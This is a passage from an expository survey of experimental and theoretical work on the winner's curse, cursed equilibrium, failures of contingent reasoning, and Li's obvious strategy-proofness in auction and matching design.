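In a common-value auction, where the item is worth the same to everyone, a bidder may overpay because she has not considered what winning would reveal about the item's value, or because she reasons well from a mistaken idea of how her rivals bid. If the mistaken idea is the only cause, telling her how they bid should stop her from overpaying. Charness and Levin's card experiment showed that people overpay even when they have no rivals, but it had no version with human opponents, so it could not show whether wrong beliefs make overpaying worse.

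### Two models of mistaken beliefs

Suppose two bidders compete in a second-price sealed-bid auction. Each receives a private signal, a whole number from 0 to 10, each equally likely. The item is worth the higher of the two signals to whoever wins it. In theory, each bidder should bid her own signal.

The item is always worth at least a bidder's own signal, and her bid does not set the price she pays, so bidding below her signal can only make her miss buying the item for less than it is worth. Bidding above 10 can only add wins at prices higher than the item could be worth. Now suppose her rival understands this and never bids below his signal. If her signal is 4, bidding 6 instead of 4 changes the result only when he bids between 4 and 6. She then pays his bid, which is at least as high as both signals, so she cannot gain. For example, if his signal is 3 and he bids 5, she pays 5 for an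 item worth 4.

A bid of 4 can still look too low to a bidder whose signal is 4. The rival's signal is 4 or less with probability 5/11, in which case the item is worth 4. Otherwise the item is worth between 5 and 10, or 7.5 on average. The bidder should therefore expect it to be worth 4 × 5/11 + 7.5 × 6/11, or about 5.91, before she learns anything from winning.

Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium (2005) explains why people might bid close to this figure. A cursed player knows how often her rivals make each bid but underestimates how far their bids depend on their signals. The parameter χ measures her cursedness. She acts as if, with probability χ, a rival's bid had nothing to do with his signal. In this auction, as Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner’s Curse?*, show, a player with signal *x* bids

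*b*(*x*) = (1 − χ)*x* + χ E[max | *x*],

where E[max | *x*] is the average value of the item given her signal alone. With whole-number signals, this average is (*x*² + *x* + 110)/22. For a signal of 4, the bids are:

| Cursedness χ | Whole-number signals | Continuous signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 5.91 | 5.80 |

Ivanov and colleagues state the formula for continuous signals and correctly suspect that it also holds for whole numbers. Suppose both bidders follow the formula, and a bidder with signal *x* considers beating a rival with signal *y*. She thinks the item is worth (1 − χ)max(*x*, *y*) + χ E[max | *x*], and she would pay his bid, (1 − χ)*y* + χ E[max | *y*]. Her perceived value exceeds the price if *y* is below *x* but not if *y* is above *x*. She therefore wants to beat only rivals with lower signals, and she does so by bidding according to the formula.

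*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) applies a different account of mistaken beliefs, level-k thinking, to the winner's curse. A level-0 player bids at random between 0 and 10, a level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A level-1 player learns nothing from winning because she believes her rivals' bids are unrelated to their signals. With a signal of 4 she bids 5.91, the same as a fully cursed player. A level-2 player expects her rivals to overbid, and one of her best replies is to bid her own signal.

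In both models, people respond perfectly to their beliefs, so a player can justify bidding above her signal only if she believes that her rivals sometimes bid below theirs.

### Bidding against oneself

Ivanov and colleagues tested these beliefs with 134 students at Ohio State University. Each student first played the auction 11 times against other students, receiving every signal from 0 to 10 once, so the experimenters learned her whole strategy. She then played 11 more rounds against a computer, which she knew would draw a signal and make the bid she had made with that signal. Nobody received feedback during the experiment.

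A student who had overbid at every signal now faced an opponent who overbid, so her best reply was to bid her signal. In one treatment, the screen showed students their earlier bids, in case they had forgotten them. In another, the experimenters prohibited bids below the signal throughout, so students knew that their rivals could not underbid. This removed the only belief that could justify overbidding.

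Ivanov and colleagues classed a student as an overbidder if at least six of her 11 bids were above her signal, by more than a quarter of a unit, but no higher than 10:

| Treatment | Students | Overbidders in part one | Still overbidders in part two | Switched to their signal or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids on screen | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

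The remaining overbidders began bidding above 10 or followed no clear pattern. In the basic treatment, those who overbid in both parts did not lower their bids in part two. Only 23 percent of their bids were best replies to their own earlier strategy, and they each lost about $2.80 on average from their mistakes.

Prohibiting low bids did not reduce overbidding either. In part one, 60.5 percent of bids in that treatment were above the signal but no higher than 10, compared with 42.8 percent in the other two treatments. The share was probably higher because students who would have underbid had to choose another bid. The average size of these overbids was almost the same.

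These results count against both models. A level-1 player has no reason to think her own past bids were random, and a cursed player who can see those bids on the screen can also see how they depended on her signal. If wrong beliefs had caused the overbidding, correcting them should have reduced it. In addition, about 31 percent of students in the basic treatment made most of their part-one bids either below their signal or above 10, and hardly any belief about rivals could justify such bids.

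### Whether wrong beliefs survive the test

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge some ways to defend the models. Students might follow a fixed rule, such as bidding the average value given their own signal, and so behave as if they held cursed beliefs without forming any. They might also fail to connect bids with signals even when they can see their own bids. Or cursedness might describe people who understand their rivals' strategies but do not revise their estimate of the item's value when they imagine winning. Under this last defence, the curse comes from faulty contingent reasoning, not from wrong beliefs about rivals.

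Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) argue in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"* that Ivanov and colleagues misused the theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of their observations.

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, object that the test assumes exact best replies. If a rival bids his signal, every bid at or above one's own signal earns the same, because the price never exceeds the item's value. Overbidding costs money only when the rival overbids too, and even then it may not cost much. Camerer and colleagues therefore assume that people choose better bids more often, but not always. A player with signal *s* makes bid *b* with probability

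Pr(*b* | *s*) = exp(λ*U*(*b* | *s*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*a* | *s*)),

where *U* is the average payoff from a bid, the sum runs over all available bids, and λ measures how strongly she responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 she bids at random, and as λ grows she makes costly mistakes less and less often. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone bids this way and correctly anticipates how often others make each bid.

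Players in this model often make mistakes that cost them little money, so it predicts a lot of overbidding. Camerer and colleagues repeated the main treatment and found, as before, that median bids changed little when people played against their own earlier strategy. The model, fitted only to the first part of the experiment, also predicted little change in the second. Adding cursed or level-k beliefs improved the fit.

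The persistent overbidders gave up $2.80, only about 25 cents a round, which is a good reason not to reject every belief-based model. But a model's good fit to the bids does not show how the bidders reasoned, because people who never consider what winning reveals may make the same bids. The original experiment also does not establish a failure of contingent thinking, because it had no treatment that directed students' attention to the case of winning.

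### Building the bad news into the rules

Koch and Penczynski (2015) added such a treatment in *The Winner's Curse*. In their auction, two bidders compete for an item of unknown value, and the winner pays her own bid. One bidder sees a number 3 above the value and the other sees a number 3 below it, but neither knows which she has. If each bids the number she sees, the one with the higher number wins and pays 3 more than the item is worth. The bidder with the higher number also wins whenever the two adjust their numbers by similar amounts, so winning still means that her number was too high. Bids can be up to 8 above or below the bidder's number, and in equilibrium both bid 8 below, so the winner earns 5.

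In a second game, this bad news is written into the rules. Both players know the item's two possible values, which are 6 apart, and can bid up to 8 above or below the midpoint. If the bids differ by less than 6, the winner is drawn at random and receives the lower value. If they differ by 6 or more, the higher bidder wins and receives either value with equal chance. The best replies and the equilibrium are the same as in the auction, but players no longer have to work out what winning implies.

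Koch and Penczynski also varied the opponent. Students played each game against other students and against a computer that always bid exactly its own number, or the midpoint in the second game. The students knew the computer's rule, so they did not need to guess what it would do. Among the 50 students who started with the auction and the 46 who started with the second game, the share of winners who lost money was:

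| | Human opponent | Computer opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 61% | 45% |
| Bad news stated in the rules | 32% | 13% |

Stating the bad news reduced losses by about 30 percentage points with either opponent, while replacing the human opponent with a computer reduced them by 16 to 19 points. Koch and Penczynski conclude only that reasoning about winning is at least as important a difficulty as forming beliefs. These students always played against people first, so practice may explain some of the improvement against computers. But students in another group who started the auction against the computer also bid lower than those who started against people.

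The second game also changes what players know, because both can see the two possible values. Koch and Penczynski point out that this could affect play against a person, whose beliefs a player might try to guess, but not against a computer with a fixed rule. The gap between the games was just as large against the computer.

Difficulty with beliefs also seems to depend on difficulty with contingent reasoning. In the auction, 27 of the 50 students bid well against the computer, but 17 of those 27 had earlier bid against people in ways that no belief about the opponent could justify. Koch and Penczynski suspect that most bidders never form a belief about their opponent, because they would have to work out what winning implies at the same time.

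Other experiments draw bidders' attention to the case in which they win, without telling them what winning implies. In *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, Moser (2019) used the wallet game, a common-value auction in which naive bidders can both overpay and miss profitable purchases. After a first stage of bidding, Moser told some participants whether their bid had won and let them change it. In a 2017 draft, Moser reports that this feedback reduced both kinds of mistake, but that additional information also had some harmful effects.

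Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, studied a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone stops the clock and buys. It is strategically equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her bid. The running clock reminds bidders that nobody else has been willing to pay the current price, which helped them correct for the winner's curse. Skill in revising probabilities and skill in reasoning without probabilities each helped too.

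### The same auction with an uncertain probability

Neither cursedness nor poor contingent reasoning easily explains the results in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022). Groups of four students bid for a lottery ticket, and the winner paid her bid. In a common-value auction, bidders knew the ticket's chance of paying out but not the size of the prize. In a common-probability auction, they knew the prize but not the chance.

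Suppose a ticket has a 50 percent chance of paying a prize, and a bidder's signal shows that the prize is within 10 of 60. The ticket is worth 30 on average. But the highest of four signals is too high by 6 on average, so a bidder who considers what winning the auction implies should value the ticket at 0.5 × 54, or 27. The equilibrium bid is about 25, lower than 27 because she also wants to make a profit. The ticket values and the bid are the same if the prize is 50 and the signal shows that the chance of the ticket paying is within 10 percentage points of 60 percent.

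The students nevertheless bid differently in the two auctions. They tended to bid more than the ticket was worth on their signal alone when the prize was unknown, and even less than the equilibrium amount when the chance was unknown. Other students, whom Ngangoué and Schotter asked to price the tickets outside an auction, valued both kinds close to their average payoff. The difference arose only in the auction, where students overestimated tickets with an unknown prize. Helping them with this estimate reduced the overbidding.

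Some of what researchers attribute to the winner's curse may therefore come from inflated estimates that bidders make before they consider what winning means. However, the low bids in the common-probability auction do not show that students reasoned correctly about winning, because they underestimated how much others would bid, which could have kept their own bids down.

### Two errors in a barrel of apples

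Cursedness and a failure of contingent thinking can produce the same bid, so separating them requires a choice where they lead to different decisions. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner’s Curse*, designed such a choice using a barrel of ten apples. The barrel is equally likely to be good, meaning all ten apples are good, or bad, meaning one to nine of them are bad. A participant and a computer each draw an apple, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's apple. Each then accepts or rejects the barrel. If both accept, the computer gets it. The participant earns 100 points if she gets a good barrel or avoids a bad one, and nothing otherwise.

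She knows that the computer accepts after drawing a good apple and rejects after drawing a bad one. She can therefore get the barrel only if the computer drew a bad apple, which proves the barrel is bad. She should reject it even if her own apple was good.

In some rounds she chooses without knowing the computer's decision, and in others she sees it first. In a third kind of round, she can pay 10 points to see it. The price is wasted on someone who reasons correctly, since she will reject the barrel anyway. Louis compares four ways of reasoning:

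| Reasoning | Computer's choice hidden | Computer has rejected | Pays to see the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | rejects | rejects | no |
| Always cursed | follows her apple | follows her apple | no |
| Cursed until she sees the choice | follows her apple | rejects | no |
| Contingent thinking fails, not cursed | follows her apple | rejects | yes |

The last kind of player understands that the computer's decision reveals its apple, but forgets that she gets the barrel only if the computer rejects it. She therefore sees the decision as a useful second draw. If a fraction *q* of the apples in a bad barrel are bad, she values this information at 50*q*(1 − *q*) points. That is 12.5 points if half the apples are bad, which is more than the price, but only 4.5 if one or nine are bad. Someone who is cursed until she sees the computer's choice does not expect to learn anything from it, so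 she has no reason to pay.

Louis ran 40 rounds without feedback with 97 students in Zurich. After drawing a good apple, they correctly rejected the barrel 31 percent of the time when the computer's choice was hidden and 60 percent when they saw that it had rejected the barrel. From these decisions, Louis classed 32 students as sophisticated, 30 as naive and 5 as random. The other 30 tended to follow their apple when the choice was hidden but reject the barrel when they saw the computer reject it. Louis calls them "Groucho Marx" types, after the comedian's joke about resigning from any club that would have him as a member.

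These 30 students paid to see the computer's choice 48 percent of the time, while the naive and sophisticated students paid about a third of the time. They paid most often when about half the apples in a bad barrel were bad, as the formula predicts. The other students showed no such pattern. In a statistical model fitted to all the decisions, an estimated 51 percent of people are cursed, 28 percent have only a failure of contingent thinking, and 21 percent reason correctly. Adding a fourth type, people who are cursed only until they see the choice, did not improve the fit, and their estimated share was 5 percent.

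This is the most direct evidence that the two errors are distinct, but the share of people who make each one is uncertain. Counting students by type makes the naive and Groucho Marx groups equally large, while in the statistical model almost twice as many people are cursed as have a pure failure of contingent thinking. Students who should never have paid did so a third of the time. Louis had predicted that only Groucho Marx types would pay, but saw the results before developing the formula for how much they would value the information. The test also assumes that a person whose cursedness would disappear once she saw the choice cannot foresee this. If she could, she might pay too.

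### Letting the order of moves matter

The original cursed equilibrium does not distinguish between a rival's action that a player sees and one the player only imagines. Eyster and Rabin suggested that people probably neglect what a rival's actions reveal more when they have not observed those actions. Two newer models extend cursedness to games with several moves, but treat observed actions differently.

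Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, which first circulated in 2022, assumes that players learn from events they have observed but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (2023) assumes that players underestimate how far each action depends on private information, even after they have seen the action. After each stage of the game, a player's new belief is a weighted average of her previous belief, with weight χ, and the belief implied by Bayes' rule, with weight 1 − χ.

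The two models make different predictions in the barrel example. Suppose half the apples in a bad barrel are bad and a player has drawn a good one, so she thinks the barrel is good with probability 2/3. She then sees the computer reject it. In the basic version of Cohen and Li's model, she concludes that the barrel is bad and rejects it. In the model of Fong and his co-authors, she thinks it is good with probability 2χ/3, so she accepts it if χ is above 3/4.

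In these rounds, Louis's Groucho Marx types behaved as Cohen and Li's model predicts, and so did most of Esponda and Vespa's students when they could see the computers' votes. But Louis's naive students kept following their own apple after seeing the computer reject the barrel. That fits the model of Fong and his co-authors better, so neither model alone accounts for both groups.

The models also differ when nobody has private information. Fong and his co-authors then predict the same behaviour as standard theory, because the error they model concerns only private information. Cohen and Li's model can still predict mistakes, because it also allows players to neglect information about other players' moves.

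### Modelling the missing inference

Other theories describe faulty reasoning without starting from beliefs about opponents. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) starts from implications that people fail to see, and uses bets to detect them. Suppose a voter in Esponda and Vespa's committee holds a ticket that pays if the ball is blue. An experimenter offers to change the ticket so that it also pays if the computers disagree. The computers can disagree only when the ball is blue, so the offer is worthless. A voter who would pay for it does not see that disagreement implies blue. Under the formal definition, she perceives the implication only if she places no value on the addition, whatever other winning conditions the ticket has.

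Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use a person's choices among such bets to construct the set of cases she has in mind, which may include impossible ones. Their leading example is Linda, whom Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983 as a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, in which case they would pay to add "bank teller" to a bet on "feminist and bank teller". Others may have read "and" as "or". They would pay nothing for the addition, because they would think every bank teller already counts as a "feminist and bank teller".

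The theory also distinguishes two ways to improve. A person can learn an event, which rules out some cases, as when the committee member sees the votes, or she can realise that one statement implies another without learning any new fact about the world. Rewording a problem may help in the second way. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that learning an event always improves contingent reasoning in their framework. Their result concerns which implications people recognise. It does not guarantee better choices, so it need not conflict with the harmful effects of information that Moser found.

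Missing an implication can make a bad option look attractive. Suppose option *f* pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not. Option *g* pays 3 if she is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. *f* always pays 1 more. But someone who thinks that a feminist bank teller is not a "bank teller" cannot tell whether *g* pays 3 or 1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and may choose *g* hoping to get 3 instead of 2. This confusion could not make *g* look better if the worst payoff from *f* were higher than the best payoff from *g*.

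*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* models people who stop partway through a chain of inferences. In a common-value auction, a rival's signal affects his bid, and the two bids determine who wins. To learn from winning, a bidder has to reason back from her win to what he probably bid, and from his bid to his signal. In the model, she can take a limited number of steps from things she knows and, in the simplest version, no steps from things she only imagines. She therefore works out how likely she is to win with each bid, but not what she could infer about his signal from winning. If she sees his bid, she can infer his signal from it directly.

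This explains why people choose better when they observe votes, prices or contributions. It could also explain the results in the company-purchase problem. A buyer facing one firm of unknown value has to see that whether a sale takes place depends on both her price and the firm's value, so she can infer something about the value from a sale. With two firms of known value, she only has to work out which of them she would buy at each price.

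In some cases, the model makes the same predictions as cursed equilibrium, which also amounts to reasoning from a mistaken view of what affects what. In other cases, no single mistaken view can reproduce the model's predictions. The simplest form of the model has trouble explaining some of the evidence. When Esponda and Vespa reworded the committee vote, many more participants voted correctly, even though they observed nothing new. The model can explain this only if participants treated the hypothetical disagreement as a known fact. Ngangoué and Schotter's two auctions require the same chain of inferences, so a limit on the number of inferences does not explain why people overbid in only one of them.

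The paper proposes a new test based on Kakuro, a number puzzle in which players fill a grid to match given totals. Suppose one row and one column share a corner cell and each has one other cell. The row adds up to 7 and the column to 9. A hint that the corner is 3 directly gives 4 for the other cell in the row and 6 for the other cell in the column. A hint that the other cell in the row is 4 contains the same information, but the player must work out the corner before finding the 6. The model predicts that the hint about the corner will help more, even though the puzzle has no opponents to hold wrong beliefs about.

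## Obvious dominance: a test for games that need no contingent reasoning

Designers of auctions and matching procedures want games that people can play well without contingent reasoning. Li (2017) proposed a test for such games, called obvious dominance. One choice obviously dominates another if the worst outcome that can follow it is at least as good as the best that can follow the other. The player then doesn't need to compare the two choices case by case.

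### The worst of one choice and the best of another

An information set is a group of positions in a game that a player cannot tell apart when she has to move. A bidder in the sealed-bid auction has only one, because she moves once and knows nothing about the rival bids. In the clock auction, she has one at each price where she may have to decide whether to stay. An earliest point of departure between two strategies is an information set that the player could reach with either strategy and where they first prescribe different actions.

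Let *s* and *t* be two strategies that part at information set *I*, and let Ω(*I*) be the set of states in which the player could have reached *I*. As before, a state specifies every move of chance and of the other players. Strategy *s* is obviously dominant if, for every alternative *t* and every earliest point of departure *I*,

min *u*(*s*, ω) ≥ max *u*(*t*, ω),

where the minimum and the maximum each run over all the states in Ω(*I*). The state that is worst for *s* need not be the one that is best for *t*. An ordinary dominant strategy only has to satisfy *u*(*s*, ω) ≥ *u*(*t*, ω) with the same state on both sides, so every obviously dominant strategy is also dominant. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

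For a bidder who values the object at $10, the comparison looks like this in the two auctions:

| Decision | Best strategy, at worst | Alternative, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | bids $10, does not buy: $0 | bids $11, buys for almost nothing: gains nearly $10 |
| Clock at $6 | stays until $10, does not buy: $0 | leaves: $0 |
| Clock just above $10 | leaves: $0 | stays, does not buy: $0 |

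The clock auction passes the test at every price. The sealed-bid auction fails by a wide margin, because someone who bids $1,000 might get the object for almost nothing, while someone who bids $10 might not get it at all.

The clock auction passes only because the test compares two strategies at the point where they first differ. Suppose the bidder compares leaving at $8 with leaving at $10. Before the auction starts, the plan to leave at $8 might bring her the object for $1, while the plan to leave at $10 might bring her nothing. But the two plans are identical until the price reaches $8, so if she could have bought for $1, she would have done so under either. At $8, leaving gives her nothing for certain, and staying until $10 gives her nothing at worst. The sealed-bid auction fails because any two bids differ from the start, when she might still win at a low price.

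An obviously strategy-proof mechanism also protects against collusion, in the sense that no group can depart from its obviously dominant strategies and leave every member strictly better off. If a group could, the first member to depart would get an outcome that she strictly prefers to one she might have had by keeping to her strategy, so her strategy would not have been obviously dominant.

### What a player can recognise without matching cases

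Li's main theorem concerns a player who knows when she might have to move, which actions she will have, and which outcomes could follow each sequence of her own moves, but not how the outcome depends on moves she cannot see. Two games look the same to her if they match in everything she knows. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if she can tell that it is dominant, meaning that it is dominant in every game that looks the same to her as the one she is playing.

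For example, left is dominant in only one of the two games with outcomes A, B, C and D from the first section, so a player who cannot tell the games apart cannot safely conclude that left is best. The test gives the same answer from a single game, because the worst outcome of left is C, the best outcome of right is B, and the player prefers B to C.

The general proof works the same way. If a strategy fails the test, Li constructs a game that looks the same to the player, but in which some moves by the others produce the worst outcome if she keeps to the strategy and the best if she deviates. The strategy is not dominant in that game. Conversely, if deviating sometimes gives her a better outcome in a game that looks the same, both that outcome and the worse one from keeping to the strategy are possible in the original game too, so the strategy fails the test there.

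The theorem suggests an explanation for overbidding in second-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. A player who cannot reason contingently can't tell the two auctions apart, because in both she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. But suppose she values the object at $10 and her two rivals bid $10.50 and $7. In a third-price auction, bidding $11 wins the object for $7 and earns her $3, while bidding $10 earns nothing. In a second-price auction, bidding $11 wins the object for $10.50, and she loses $0.50. Li notes that bidding above one's value is a best response to equilibrium play in the third-price auction, so people who overbid in a second-price auction may be bidding in a way that would make sense in a third-price one. Cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking instead assume that players understand the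 rules but misjudge one another. Except for players who bid at random, those theories predict no mistakes when a dominant strategy exists.

A game that passes the test can be safe to play even if its rules are too complicated to follow. Li's 2024 survey describes an American auction of radio spectrum rights, worth $19.8 billion, in which the Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their frequencies. The Commission offered each station a price, and the station could either continue or quit and stay on the air. A station that continued either sold at that price or received a lower offer. The Commission's software decided which by checking whether the remaining stations could broadcast without interfering with one another, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million constraints. Most stations could not check the software's work, but they could still see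 that they should continue while the offer exceeded what staying on the air was worth to them, and quit once it did not.

Li's second theorem concerns a planner who communicates privately with each participant and can make binding promises only about what that participant could observe. Such a planner can carry out a rule for choosing outcomes if and only if some obviously strategy-proof mechanism does.

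### What a designer has to give up

Any rule with a strategy-proof mechanism also has one in which everyone reports her preferences at once, so designers usually need to consider only games of that form. The two auctions show that this is not true for obvious strategy-proofness. A designer has to search among the possible sequences of moves, and for some rules no sequence makes the game obviously strategy-proof.

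The search is easiest when each participant is either in or out and may also pay or receive money. Examples include auctions for a single object, auctions for supply contracts, and decisions about whether to build a bridge. Li proves that in such problems every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a personal-clock auction, once the designer removes moves that nobody would make. Each participant chooses between a sure thing, such as leaving with nothing, and a tentative alternative whose price gets steadily worse for her. The television stations, for example, could keep their frequencies for certain or hold out for a sale at a falling price. The clocks are personal because prices can differ between participants and depend on what others have done. An auctioneer could raise the price faster for large firms than for small ones, or force a bidder out, without giving anyone a reason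 to misrepresent her value. If the auctioneer also wants the object to go to whoever values it most and wants only the winner to pay, the ascending auction is the only option.

Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are harder to find for problems without money. Top trading cycles is a procedure for people who each own one good. Everyone points to the owner of the good she likes best, those who form a circle trade and leave, and the rest repeat this. Reporting one's true ranking is a dominant strategy, and no group can lie and make all its members strictly better off. But Li proves that with three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism produces the same trades.

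To see why, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each like both of the others' goods better than their own. Someone must be the first to make a real choice. Suppose it is Ann, and she likes Bob's good best. If she says so, Bob and Carol may want each other's goods and trade, leaving her with her own. If she instead claims to prefer Carol's good, Carol may want Ann's good and trade with her. The best outcome of lying is therefore Carol's good, which Ann prefers to the worst outcome of telling the truth. The same argument applies if Bob or Carol goes first, so telling the truth is not obviously dominant for whoever chooses first.

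Deferred acceptance is the usual way to match applicants with schools. Applicants apply to their favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) showed that for some priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the results of deferred acceptance. If every school ranks applicants in the same order, though, letting applicants choose one at a time in that order gives the same result, and taking her favourite remaining place is obviously dominant for each applicant.

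Passing the test does not always make a game simple, either. Pycia and Troyan (2016) show in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms take the general form of what they call a millipede game, in which players take turns either claiming an outcome or passing. Some of these games are simple and common, but others require a player to plan many moves ahead, so Pycia and Troyan also propose stricter tests.

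### Preferences of someone who cannot match cases

Li's theorem describes what a player can recognise, but not what she does when no strategy passes the test. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, fill this gap with a model of preferences. (This is Luyao Zhang, not the Linchen Zhang who wrote *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*.) A person in their model looks only at the best and worst outcomes of each option *f* and values it at

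*V*(*f*) = α(*f*) × best + (1 − α(*f*)) × worst,

where α(*f*), between 0 and 1, measures her optimism about that option. She can be more optimistic about one option than another. Suppose the bidder with a value of $10 thinks that a bid of $10 could gain her $10 or nothing, and that a bid of $11 could gain her $10 or lose her $1. With an optimism of 0.3 about the first bid and 0.4 about the second, she values them at $3 and $3.40, and overbids.

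Zhang and Levin prove that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if everyone with preferences of this kind prefers it to any alternative at every information set they could reach. Their proof considers a person who expects the worst from the strategy and the best from the alternative. If this person does not prefer the alternative, nobody with these preferences does.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, allow for people who rule out some possibilities. Their decision-maker has in mind a set of probability distributions over the states, each one a theory of how things might turn out. She prefers *f* to *g* if

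min E[*u*(*f*)] > max E[*u*(*g*)],

where E is the expected value under a particular theory. The minimum and maximum run over two overlapping sets of theories, which may be the same set. If that set contains a single theory, she maximises expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, her comparison is that of obvious dominance, apart from ties.

An example shows what lies in between. Suppose the highest rival bid is $5 with probability *p*, and otherwise equally likely to be $10.50 or $30. The bidder still values the object at $10, and she believes that *p* is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Her average earnings are then:

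| Bid | At worst | At best |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $11 | $1.85 | $2.90 |
| $31 | −$4.15 | −$1.10 |

She ranks a bid of $10 above a bid of $31, because $2.00 is more than −$1.10. She cannot rank the $10 bid above a bid of $11, because $2.00 is less than $2.90. If she considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1, she could not rule out $31 either. Ruling out $31 but not $11 is an advantage over the original test, which gives no reason to expect small overbids more often than large ones.

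An older model by Truman Bewley also describes a cautious person with several theories in mind, but she compares two options under one theory at a time. The bid of $10 earns at least 10 cents more than the bid of $11 under every value of *p* she considers, so she prefers it. Echenique and colleagues' bidder does not compare bids this way, so she may evaluate the high bid as if it came with a better value of *p*, as though bidding aggressively would persuade her rivals to bid less.

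The two models also differ in whether a person can always rank her options. Zhang and Levin's formula gives every option a value, so she always has a preference. Echenique and colleagues leave some pairs of options unranked and suggest that she then keeps whichever option she already has in mind. To be safe, a designer must therefore choose rules under which a person would give up a lie even if she started with lying in mind.

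### Between dominance and obvious dominance

Most people are neither perfect at matching cases nor completely unable to do it. One way to describe the middle ground is to let a player sort the states into groups and compare the worst with the best inside each group. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Partition Obvious Preference and Mechanisms Design*, give an example with two options, here called Up and Down:

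| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 20 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Down | 25 | 22 | 10 | 20 |

Down is better than Up in every state, but it is not obviously dominant, because its lowest payoff is 10 and Up's highest is 20. Suppose the player can separate states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. In the first pair, Down pays at least 22 and Up at most 20. In the second, Down pays at least 10 and Up at most 8. She can now see that Down is better by considering two groups instead of four states. This test is the same as obvious dominance if all the states are in one group, and the same as ordinary dominance if each state has its own group.

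Grouping helps less in the sealed-bid auction. A bidder who compares $10 with $11 can put all rival bids above $10 in one group, since bidding $10 then earns nothing and bidding $11 earns nothing at best. But she has to keep every rival bid below $10 separate. If she groups $3 with $8, bidding $10 earns $2 at worst and bidding $11 earns $7 at best, although her two options earn the same against either rival bid. Esponda and Vespa's rewording removes the need to separate these cases by telling the bidder to ignore those in which her choice makes no difference. Chew and Wang (2022) used the sure-thing principle to weaken obvious dominance, according to Linchen Zhang's review.

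Players might instead find it easier to reason about some people than about others. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, divide the participants into groups whose members can, for example, talk before the game. For each plan the others in her group might follow, a player compares the worst outcome of her strategy with the best outcome of deviating, letting only the outsiders' actions vary. The requirement is ordinary strategy-proofness when everyone is in one group and obvious strategy-proofness when everyone is alone.

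Arribillaga and colleagues apply this idea to votes between two alternatives, such as a majority vote among three people. No order of voting is obviously strategy-proof, because the first to vote may support her favourite and see it lose, or oppose it and see it win. Suppose instead that two voters in the same group vote simultaneously, and the third votes after seeing their votes. Each of the first two can hold her partner's vote fixed. If her partner supports her favourite, she can make it win by voting for it. If her partner opposes it, she gains nothing by also voting against it, because it would then lose. The third voter already knows the other votes. This procedure therefore passes the weaker test.

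Nagel and Saitto (2023), in *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, replace the yes-or-no test with a ranking of all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning they require. As Linchen Zhang describes the steps, they first merge consecutive moves by the same player if she learns nothing relevant to her payoff in between. At each remaining move, they repeatedly remove any action whose best payoff is no higher than the worst payoff of another action, until no more can be removed. The complexity of the mechanism is the largest number of actions left at any move. In the auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7 and a bidder whose value is $3.50, they would remove only the bid of $0, which never wins. The other seven bids remain because each could win the object for nothing but could also fail to earn anything.

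A ranking lets designers weigh simplicity against other goals when no mechanism passes the strict test. Nagel and Saitto use their ranking to compare procedures for stable matching, including cases where obvious strategy-proofness is impossible. They also consider sales of several units in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of her purchases. By their measure, the simplest way to reach this result is an ascending auction that Lawrence Ausubel proposed in 2004.

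### An obviously dominant vote that most people miss

The test assumes that a player knows which outcomes each strategy could produce. In the committee vote with one computer that always votes red, voting blue always wins the prize and voting red cannot do better, so blue is obviously dominant. Yet only about 15 percent of Esponda and Vespa's participants chose blue in the ordinary version.

Someone who knew that voting blue always wins would have no reason to vote red. But working this out takes contingent reasoning, even though she only has to evaluate one option, not compare two. Li's player receives the range of outcomes as part of her description of the game, whereas the participants received a voting rule and had to derive the range from it.

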